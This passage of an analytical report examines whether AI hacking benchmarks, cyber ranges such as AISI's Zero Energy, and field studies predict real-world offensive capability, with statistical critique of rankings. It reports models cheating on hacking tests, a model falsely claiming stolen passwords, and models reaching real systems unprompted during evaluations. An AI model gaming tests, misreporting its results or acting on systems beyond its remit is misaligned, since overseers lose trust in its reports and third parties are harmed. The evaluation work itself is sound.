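Mythos 5.1 had the most validated findings, but Sol had the most on one of the three projects, and GLM-5.3 found issues that neither of the others did. The searches cost about $303 for Mythos 5.1, $30 for Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues as high or critical, and automated tests confirmed 31 at high severity. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it high and Sol treated it as documented behaviour, while Echo's tests put it at low severity.

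Echo concludes that it makes little sense to ask which model is best at finding vulnerabilities, because different models find different ones. This suits a vendor that wants customers to look beyond any single model, and the overlap figures have another possible explanation. Suppose the packages contained N issues and each model had the same chance p of finding any one of them, purely by luck. The expected numbers would be:

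- found by exactly one model: 3Np(1 − p)²
- found by exactly two: 3Np²(1 − p)
- found by all three: Np³

With N = 287 and p = 1/6, these come to about 100, 20 and 1.3, almost exactly what Echo observed. The match is less impressive than it looks, because two adjustable numbers only have to fit three results. Still, the models may have no distinctive strengths. Each may find about a sixth of the flaws, and two runs of the same model might overlap as little as runs of different models do. Heelan's o3 runs were about that erratic, finding a known flaw in 8 of 100 attempts. Running each model several times would show which explanation is right, but Mitchell mentions no repeated runs.

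Both explanations make rankings based on a single score less reliable. If the models specialise, their order depends on which software the tester chose. If the differences are luck, each model would find about 48 issues on average, and chance would typically move its total up or down by about six. On a single project, with about 16 finds per model, a lead of five could easily be chance, so Sol's lead on one project may be luck.

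The estimate also implies that about 166 issues remained that none of the three models had found. That number could be far off. It is probably too low if some issues are much easier than others for every model, and it may be too high if the models specialise. But even the best of the three probably missed most of the issues, and a company that searched its software only with the top-ranked model could easily leave flaws that an attacker could find with the $22 model.

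## Do results on simulated networks carry over to real ones?

Finding a flaw in production software is only one part of an attack on an organisation, and attackers often skip this step. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, note that in most real breaches, attackers reuse stolen passwords, combine configuration mistakes, trick users or exploit unpatched flaws. Test designers build cyber ranges to measure much of this work.

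### How AISI scores a range

AISI's experts build a range by setting up a network of machines, services and vulnerabilities and arranging them into a chain that starts just after the attacker gets onto the network. For The Last Ones, its 32-step corporate network, AISI reports how many runs reached the end and the average number of steps completed, within a limit on how much text the model can process. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. The average number of steps separates models that would all score zero on completed runs. It also implies that Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps.

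On a long chain of steps, small differences in reliability per step have a large effect on the completion rate. If each step succeeds with probability s and any failure ends the run, the chance of finishing 32 steps is s³². Mythos Preview's 30% completion rate then corresponds to a success rate of 96.3% per step. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished 6 of 10 runs, which corresponds to 98.4% per step. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the completion rate. With only ten runs of each version, some of the doubling may be luck.

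This calculation is too simple, because an agent can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others. If all the steps were equally hard and allowed no retries, the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. They reached about 18, so the hardest steps probably come late in the chain.

A chain of steps can also leave skills needed only near the end untested if a model gets stuck before then. On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to finish that range.

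### CTFs and The Last Ones

AISI has tested several models on both expert-level CTFs and The Last Ones. The CTF scores in the table come from gentic.news, a technology news site.

| Model | Expert CTFs | The Last Ones, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |

The two models with similar CTF scores also had similar range results, and GPT-5.4, whose CTF score was clearly lower, never finished the range. This is consistent with skill at isolated tasks predicting skill at chaining them, but the evidence is weak. If GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview were equally good at the range and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would have all three about one time in ten by chance.

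The order of the top two models is even less certain. AISI originally reported an expert CTF score of 73% for Mythos Preview, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. The report on the newer Mythos version also lists three completed runs for GPT-5.5 instead of two, which would tie the two models on the range.

Both models solved about 70% of expert CTFs but finished the range, The Last Ones, in 20 to 30% of runs. If each of the range's 32 steps were as hard as an expert CTF, with a 70% chance of success, a model would finish about once in 90,000 runs. Most steps must therefore be much easier than that, or leave plenty of room for retries. A developer can't convert a CTF score into a range score without knowing how hard each step is and what happens after a mistake.

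### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route in it. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range with no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description of the range, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic,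 and automated protection runs on the machines.

The models started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but they had no network account. AISI told them only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To prove they had succeeded, they had to recover a hash, a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

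| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, of completed runs | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be far above Sol's.

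The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the range to go unsolved for much longer. Both Astra models solved it every time, so it can now distinguish them only by time and cost.

The builders of the Zero Energy range misconfigured a router, which made the task easier. Models could make connections that appeared to come from inside the network and use them to reach protected internal services. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first, so a solve is not evidence that a model could have done that. But real networks have accidental misconfigurations too, and this one went unfixed through five months of work by specialists. In that respect, the range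 was probably more realistic than intended.

Other simplifications make the result harder to apply to a well-run company. Nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that help keep passwords safe, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users, old systems or cloud services for managing accounts, although AISI notes that most organisations now rely on such services. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking requests were also off, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states, so the results don't show what the public could get the models to do.

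Some of these differences could make a real network easier to attack. Old systems and careless users often let intruders in, and a human attacker could guide the model or give it a bigger budget. But the missing defenders and disabled Windows protections make the simulated networks easier to attack. No published test shows the net effect of these differences.

According to Constantin, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. A model can earn that rating without developing zero-day exploits if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes much closer to testing this ability than to testing zero-day development. But it lacks several protections, so it may be easier to attack than the fully hardened targets that Irregular found Astra could not break into.

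### Extra machines and firewalls

Few experiments have tested separately how much each missing feature matters. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, tried to do this with known vulnerabilities in four settings:

- 17 challenges with one vulnerable machine;
- seven with several machines, where the agent doesn't know how many are vulnerable;
- five chains, in which the agent can reach some machines only through others;
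- three with a vulnerable web application behind a firewall that filters out suspicious requests.

Each model had up to five attempts per challenge. The table gives the share of the available credit that four commercial models earned.

| Model | One machine | Several machines | Chains | Behind a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 26% | 32% | 0% |
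| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |

(GPT-5-mini's 32% may be a misprint. Its overall score implies about 12%.)

Every model did worse with several machines than with one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless machines among them, which were fully patched copies of ordinary web software. But the drops could easily come from a handful of challenges, and the main example doesn't quite fit this explanation. Several models could exploit a particular flaw on its own, but none could exploit it in a challenge that Liu and colleagues say also included harmless machines. But their label for that challenge places it in a group where every machine is vulnerable, so other vulnerable machines may have distracted the models instead.

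The scores of zero against firewalls are also hard to interpret. The firewalls were current versions with no publicly known flaws, so an agent had to find a new way past them. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a general threat. But an attacker blocked by a good firewall can look for another way in, and these three challenges offered none. The models were also fairly weak for late 2025, and the conclusion didn't hold for long, since six months later Mythos Preview was completing a simulated corporate takeover.

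### Who is watching?

An automatic filter is a much simpler defence than a security team that notices an intruder, cuts off a machine and changes the passwords. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy has only automated monitoring and response.

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index comes closer to testing this. It uses network traffic, machine logs and intrusion-detection alerts to measure how far a model gets through the stages of an attack on a live Windows network. These records prevent a model from getting credit for an attack it only claims to have made. They could also show how often the model would have been noticed, but not whether anyone would have acted on the alerts.

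Defenders may make a large difference, because evasion was the one skill that barely improved in Irregular's comparison of Sol and Astra. Zero Energy may therefore overstate how much more dangerous Astra is than Sol on a network with an attentive security team, though probably not on one where nobody reads the alerts.

### Ten professionals on a university network

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with people on the live computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines, mostly running Unix-based systems, and the university required monthly vulnerability scans, strict patching and firewalls on individual machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. The professionals and the AI agents all had accounts with a student's permissions.

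The researchers had also built a harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model writes instructions for several other agents and a separate component checks their findings. They ran two versions for 16 hours each but counted only the first ten hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mix of models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subordinate agents.

Each vulnerability earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one, and for technical complexity. Complexity combined how hard the flaw was to detect (D) and how hard it was to exploit (E):

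- exploited: D + E
- confirmed but not exploited: D − 0.2E

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. Those nine earned 54 points for severity, so at least three must have been critical, since nine findings at the next level down would have earned only 45. It also came second on severity alone. Severity may be a better measure of danger than the overall score, because an attacker gains nothing from choosing a difficult flaw over an easy one.

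The human results suggest the network wasn't an especially hard target. All ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them control of a system or administrator access. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two people noticed. The AI agents made more false reports than the people and had trouble with graphical interfaces. But some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

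Lin and colleagues also looked at CTF scores, which makes this study unusually useful here. They ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on Cybench and compared it with CyAgent, a simpler harness:

| System | Cybench | Score on the university network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |

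With the same model, the ARTEMIS and CyAgent harnesses scored almost equally on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much on the live network. This is probably partly because CyAgent ended its own run in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS could summarise its progress, clear its memory and continue. CTFs seldom test this ability to keep working, because a task ends when the agent has the flag. Lin and colleagues had expected ARTEMIS to help little on Cybench because its advantage is in planning work across many machines.

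In CyAgent, GPT-5 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly behind it on the network. Each system had only one run on the network, so the reversal may be due to chance. A gap of 53.2 to 19.4 is harder to attribute to chance, although it too could change in a second run.

The study is much weaker evidence about defences, because nobody was trying to remove the agents from the network and the agents had no reason to hide. A researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them, and someone from the university's IT department watched the network for problems, but both were there to prevent damage.

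### Inside government systems

AISI has also tested models against a staging copy of its own research platform, as described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The copy had the same configuration and defences as the live platform but no real users or data. The models began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

One model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user take over other users' work and read their data. The search cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the chain but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted it, and AISI notes that combining several techniques in this way is similar to the skill its ranges test. This is about the most direct evidence available that range skills work on a real system. It also shows that a serious attack can take far fewer than 32 steps if the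 attacker starts in the right place.

When AISI had the models read only the source code, they produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. Agents that could act on the running system produced more conclusive results because they could check whether an attack worked.

AISI also found that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. Catching an intruder would therefore have depended on which product the organisation had bought and whether someone followed up the alert.

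The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's science and technology department, ran a similar exercise with AISI. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes it as part of an effort to use frontier models safely in cyber defence across government. In both cases the system's owner invited the models in. Such exercises are good evidence of what a model can do with some initial access, but weak evidence of whether an outsider could have gained that access.

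### What attackers have done with AI

Real attackers don't have the owner's help. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a group that it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. The group relied mainly on standard hacking tools. A few of the attacks succeeded, even though Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Models also make false reports when they search code.

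Some models have reached real systems without any attacker directing them there. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, appears to have been one of these cases. (OpenAI has said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.) In most cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Though unintended, these incidents are quite good evidence of how models perform against real targets, because the systems were in use and nobody had prepared them for a test.

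Criminals' use of AI seems to have risen later in the year. In September, experts had not yet seen attacks increase to match the record number of patches software makers were issuing. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

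The NCSC found that these tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. UltraViolet Cyber (2026), a security company, describes a case that fits this pattern. An attacker using AI went from first access to broad control of an organisation's cloud systems in about 72 hours, with known techniques and no zero-day.

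These reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and the NCSC describes the activity as noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing from the evidence. Known techniques were enough for these attackers, who seem to have used mostly cheap models, so the lack of new techniques doesn't show what Astra could do without safeguards.

### Do real attacks need the hardest skills?

Many results on simulated networks clearly don't carry over to real ones. ARTEMIS found critical vulnerabilities on the university network using models from 2025, months before any model had finished The Last Ones. Those models might well have completed no runs of that range. The tasks were different, since ARTEMIS could choose any of 8,000 machines and got credit for each flaw, while an agent completes a range only by reaching one particular goal. An attacker who will take any victim can choose targets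 as freely as ARTEMIS did, and on a much larger scale.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched a year of real AI-enabled attacks to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The patterns they found give reason to doubt that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, is a good measure of how dangerous they are.

The hardest ranges are more informative about well-protected targets. An attacker who wants one company's research can't switch to an easier target, and if the company has removed the usual mistakes, the attacker may have to work out something new, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy. A model's results on ranges of different difficulty are therefore best read as a rough guide to which organisations it threatens. AISI interpreted the first completion of The Last Ones this way, as evidence that Mythos Preview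 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The Zero Energy result extends this conclusion to at least some better-protected networks, provided nobody is actively defending them.

A government that had relied on Zero Energy to warn it of AI attacks in general would have had no warning until the end of 2026, about a year after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign.

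## How closely do the scores move together across models?

Testers can check whether capture-the-flag and cyber-range scores predict performance against real software by running the same models on those tests and on real targets, then seeing whether the scores rise and fall together. Few such comparisons exist. The most informative is still Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has also published both models' scores on several other tests.

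Improvements are hard to compare in percentage points, because a model that starts at 94% can gain at most six. Odds, the number of successes per failure, partly avoid this problem. On the multi-stage scenarios, Sol's score of 27% gives odds of 0.37 (27/73). Astra's 59% gives odds of 1.44 (59/41), which is 3.9 times as high.

| Test | Task | Sol | Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
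| Irregular's short evasion tasks | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Trigger past flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit past flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| FrontierCyber | Reach a goal on a real system | 15% | 38% | 3.5 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a multi-stage attack | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a compiled program does | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
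| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | Exploit recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 |

The table leaves out Irregular's two other sets of short tasks because Astra scored 100% on both, and odds have no finite value at 100%.

Astra is ahead on every test, though only slightly in evasion, and the size of the gap varies widely. A reader who saw only the SEC-bench Pro scores would have expected a small improvement on real systems, while one who saw the scores on recent ExploitBench flaws would have expected a much larger improvement than FrontierCyber measured. On AISI's Zero Energy range, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

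The odds are only a rough guide, because the tests count attempts differently and some include unsolvable tasks. If about 65% of ExploitGym's instances are solvable, Astra's odds of solving those are 2.1 times Sol's, not 1.7 times.

### Scenarios and real systems

The improvement on CyScenarioBench came closest to the improvement on FrontierCyber. With one pair of models this could be a coincidence, but the design of the scenarios gives some reason to expect it. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company starts from a real incident, maps the choices the attacker had and what each one required, and builds a new, private environment around that map. The environments include security monitoring that reacts to the attacker and simulated employees whom the model may try to deceive. A model also has to recover from its own mistakes, which a short task seldom requires. Irregular acknowledges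 that the scenarios still cannot fully reproduce a real organisation's defences or staff.

The short tasks and the scenarios have been informative at different times. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best models scored near zero on its hard short tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Around then, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that some recent models had mostly saturated the short tasks, while no model had solved any of the scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. Later, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%.

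Two tests can depend on the same ability and still show almost no correlation. If one is much harder, every model scores near zero on it while their scores on the easier one vary. Once models are good enough for their scores on the harder test to vary, they may all be near the maximum on the easier one.

FrontierCyber has a similar puzzle, because neither Sol's nor Astra's scores fall steadily as the predicted difficulty rises. No one knows in advance how hard a challenge without a planted flaw is, so Irregular predicts its difficulty from features such as how closely researchers have already examined the software, which defences are on and how many steps an attack is likely to need. Sol solved 14% of the challenges in the Easy tier, 15% in Medium and 17% in Hard. Chance could easily explain the slight rise, but it is odd that the rate didn't fall. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, so it also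 did better on Hard than on Medium.

Astra did much better on the Easy tier, so the difficulty predictions clearly captured something, though Sol's results alone don't show this. Perhaps many of the Easy challenges required a skill that Astra had and Sol lacked. Irregular treats its predictions as provisional and advises reading results across the whole suite, since any one challenge's rating can be wrong.

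Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but there were only seven, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about one time in twenty, so the zeros don't rule out some ability at this level. In a separate assessment for OpenAI, Astra developed a working exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel in less than 12 hours.

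Adding more models to this comparison is expensive because it means running the old ones again. Irregular compares models only on the same version of FrontierCyber and at the same time, because real software changes and flaws that were unknown in June may have public write-ups by September.

### One scale for fifteen benchmarks

Epoch AI has tried to get round the shortage of direct comparisons by merging about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, the Cyber-ECI. It adapted the method behind its general Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single ability number, θ. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, d, and a steepness, a, for how sharply scores rise with ability. With c as the highest achievable score, the expected score is:

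score = c / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score half the maximum. Two models that never took the same test can still have comparable ability estimates if other models' results link those tests.

The scale depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI estimated the highest achievable scores as 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym, though any ceiling of 50% or more for ExploitGym gave similar results. Some benchmarks score a single attempt, while others count a success in any of eight or sixteen attempts. The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's skill at everything from turning plain instructions into commands to taking over a simulated network.

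On this scale, the version of Mythos Preview that companies received in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was much closer to GPT-5.5. That explains some of the disagreement about whether Mythos was special, and saturated tests explain more of it.

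The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, so it can't settle how large Mythos Preview's lead was in finding flaws.

### Why rising together proves little

Scores on different hacking tests could be correlated across models because nearly all scores rise over time, as newer models tend to be larger and have more training and better tools. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since both increase with age.

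Suppose scores on two tests each rise by five points with every generation of models, over ten generations. Each model also does somewhat better or worse than its generation's average, typically by five points, and how it does on one test has nothing to do with how it does on the other. The trend contributes a variance of about 206 to each test's scores and the individual differences contribute 25. The expected correlation across the ten models is roughly:

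206 / (206 + 25) = 0.89

Among models of the same generation, the expected correlation is zero. Despite the overall correlation of 0.89, someone choosing between two current models could not use their scores on one test to predict which would do better on the other.

Kearns found this kind of problem in general language benchmarks. Standard statistical methods extracted one dominant factor from the scores. This factor appeared to reflect model size, though it could be mistaken for general ability. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the factor disappeared, and the resulting estimates of ability better predicted scores on new benchmarks.

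A shared trend can still help with forecasting. If scores on both tests have risen together for two years, a further rise on one is some reason to expect a rise on the other. The forecast fails when a developer trains a model specifically for one kind of task. For instance, models trained to fix ordinary software bugs did badly on CyberGym.

A better check is whether a model ahead of the trend on one test is also ahead on the other. Mythos Preview was well ahead on exploitation but not clearly ahead on discovery, though that is only one model.

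### CyberGym's "reliable proxy"

*CyberGym* includes one of the few experiments that compare benchmark scores with the discovery of new flaws. It tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with 1,748 programs to attack. The models received no description of a flaw and could look for any that caused a crash.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Past flaws reproduced, with a description | 9.4% | 22.0% |
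| Crashes in current software | 16 | 56 |
| Distinct zero-days confirmed by hand | 7 | 22 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 found four of the same zero-days. GPT-5 found another 18, and GPT-4.1 found another three. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. *CyberGym* concludes that the benchmark is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities".

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 at both tasks, but very weak evidence about the benchmark. With only two models, the correlation between the scores is always exactly 1 or −1 unless the models tie on either task, because any two points lie on a straight line.

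GPT-4.1 found about 0.4 zero-days per hundred programs and GPT-5 about 1.3, both far below their success rates on the benchmark. Some of those programs may have had no flaw to find.

GPT-5's lead on the benchmark also depended on its reasoning effort, since at minimal effort it scored below GPT-4.1. The discovery experiment used high effort. Repeating it at minimal effort would have been a harder test of the proxy, since GPT-4.1 would then have had the higher benchmark score and been expected to find more.

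### How many models are enough?

Even six models leave a correlation very uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval is to convert the correlation, r, to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With six models, the standard error is 0.58, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.03 to 2.23. This converts back to a correlation between about 0 and 0.98, so the two tests could be anything from almost unrelated to almost interchangeable.

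| Models tested | 95% interval when the observed correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

A tester would need about 27 models to be reasonably confident that the true correlation was above 0.6. They may need more, because the formula treats the models as independent and several usually come from the same developer. Milner and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of 0.60 between raw and verified CTF scores across six models, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.95.

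Noise makes correlations look too low, the opposite effect to a shared trend. If only 70% of the variation in each test's scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.9 will be measured as about 0.63. More runs per model would reduce the noise, but not the uncertainty from having few models.

### When the order changes

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that rankings are stable. It tested seven AI systems on five pieces of software whose flaws had no public descriptions or fixes at the time. Four had flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a variant of a protocol built for the study. Automatic graders scored the systems from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Each score averages results with and without a hint about the flaw's location.

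| Model | Harness | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0.600 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 0.593 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | 0.533 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 0.133 |
| OpenAI model through Daybreak Blue | Codex | 0.133 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenCode | 0.044 |

(Daybreak Blue is an OpenAI programme that gives approved users access to its models for security work.)

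The researchers also tested three older systems on 209 public memory flaws. GPT-5.5 reproduced 201 (96%), Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 167 (80%) and GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 161 (77%). Heldt and colleagues warn against concluding that scores were lower on nonpublic flaws because the systems could not rely on memorized information, since the two parts of the study used different models, tasks and scoring. On the public flaws, the systems also received a crash report and only had to reproduce the effects of a known exploit.

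The order of Opus 5 and Sol is more informative, because both models have also taken other tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 70% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 22.0% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | 12.5% | 55.9% |
| Nonpublic flaws, attack score | 0.600 | 0.133 |
| BB Arena, private web challenges solved | 22 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

Sol is ahead in the three rows that OpenAI published and behind in the other two. The last row comes from BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a ranking by a company that also sells such challenges. The gap of ten challenges in that row could just about be luck, so the row adds only a little support.

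Refusals may explain part of the reversal. OpenAI ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the safeguards that customers encounter, while Opus 5 sometimes refuses hacking tasks, as it did on CatastropheBench. In the nonpublic study, refusals may have lowered Sol's score instead. But the Daybreak Blue system scored the same as Sol, which suggests that refusals were not the main cause, unless the programme still restricted exploit writing. Heldt and colleagues also ran the newer GPT-6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, and its 17 attacks averaged only 0.118.

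The harness could also affect the results, since Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code and Sol only in Codex. But it can't explain all the differences between models, because four models in the same OpenCode harness ranged from 0.044 to 0.593.

With only five targets, chance and the choice of software are also plausible explanations. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol equals the difference between complete success and complete failure on two or three targets. The researchers chose software they knew well, which may have favoured some models' strengths. The tests in OpenAI's rows mostly involve memory errors and compiled code, so Sol might be better at those and worse at other attacks.

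Attack scores did not predict repair scores in this study, even though each system had to attack and repair the same flaws. Qwen3.8 Max, for example, came third in attack and scored zero in repair. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.05, but with only seven systems the true correlation could still be strongly positive or negative.

### Scores that reflect something other than skill

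Cheating can change the order of models if some cheat much more than others. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every attempt. On average the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. For some models the pass rate was up to five times the honest rate. A model with an honest rate of 10% could therefore rank above one that honestly solved 40%. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating overall, but four of them cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

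A model can score well on tests that only require it to judge whether a piece of code is vulnerable by flagging almost everything, a weakness that AISLE's results on patched code also showed. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 models on pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired. To get a pair right, a model had to flag the flawed function and clear the repaired one. A model that flags code at random gets about as many pairs exactly backwards as it gets right, and for 37 of the 68 models, the difference between those two counts was too small to rule out random flagging. Almost all the models tended to give the same answer for both functions in a pair.

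Generally stronger models also do not always find more real flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on one production codebase whose flaws were not public. After review, 265 security flaws remained. The best combination found 60.4% of them over its two runs, and 14.3% were each found by only one model. The most advanced models made few false reports, but some much cheaper models found about as many flaws.

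Echo's comparison of three models left open whether models find different flaws because they have different strengths or because of luck. The repeated runs also help answer this question. For each model, Galea Curmi and Wilde divided the number of flaws found in both runs by the number found in at least one, which gave results from 0.35 to 0.83. Some models found a largely different set of flaws on the second run, so luck probably explains a good part of the low overlap between models.

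### Does practice on one kind of test help with another?

Training experiments can test for a shared skill more directly than correlations. If practice on CTFs makes a model better at exploiting real software, the two tasks must have something in common. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training three open-weight models for security work. Their scores rose by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on a pooled set of CTFs. One model reached 63.24% on CyberGym, placing tenth on the public leaderboard.

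Scores rose on both kinds of test, but the training included both kinds of task. The team built 69,854 practice environments from public vulnerability records and 9,312 from CTFs, plus others based on the Linux kernel, firmware and ordinary programming. Each gain could have come entirely from practice on similar tasks, without training on one kind improving scores on the other. The larger gain was on the kind of task with more practice environments, which fits that explanation, but the tests also differ in difficulty and in how much room the models had to improve. Some of the public vulnerabilities used in training may also resemble those in CyberGym.

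To separate these explanations, the team could train one copy of a model only on CTFs and another only on past vulnerabilities, with equal amounts of practice, and give both copies both tests. If a copy improved on the test it hadn't practised, that would be evidence of a shared skill, particularly if a third copy, trained on ordinary programming, improved less. Testing all three on current software would then show whether either kind of practice helps with flaws nobody has found yet.

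## How much do budget and tools change a score?

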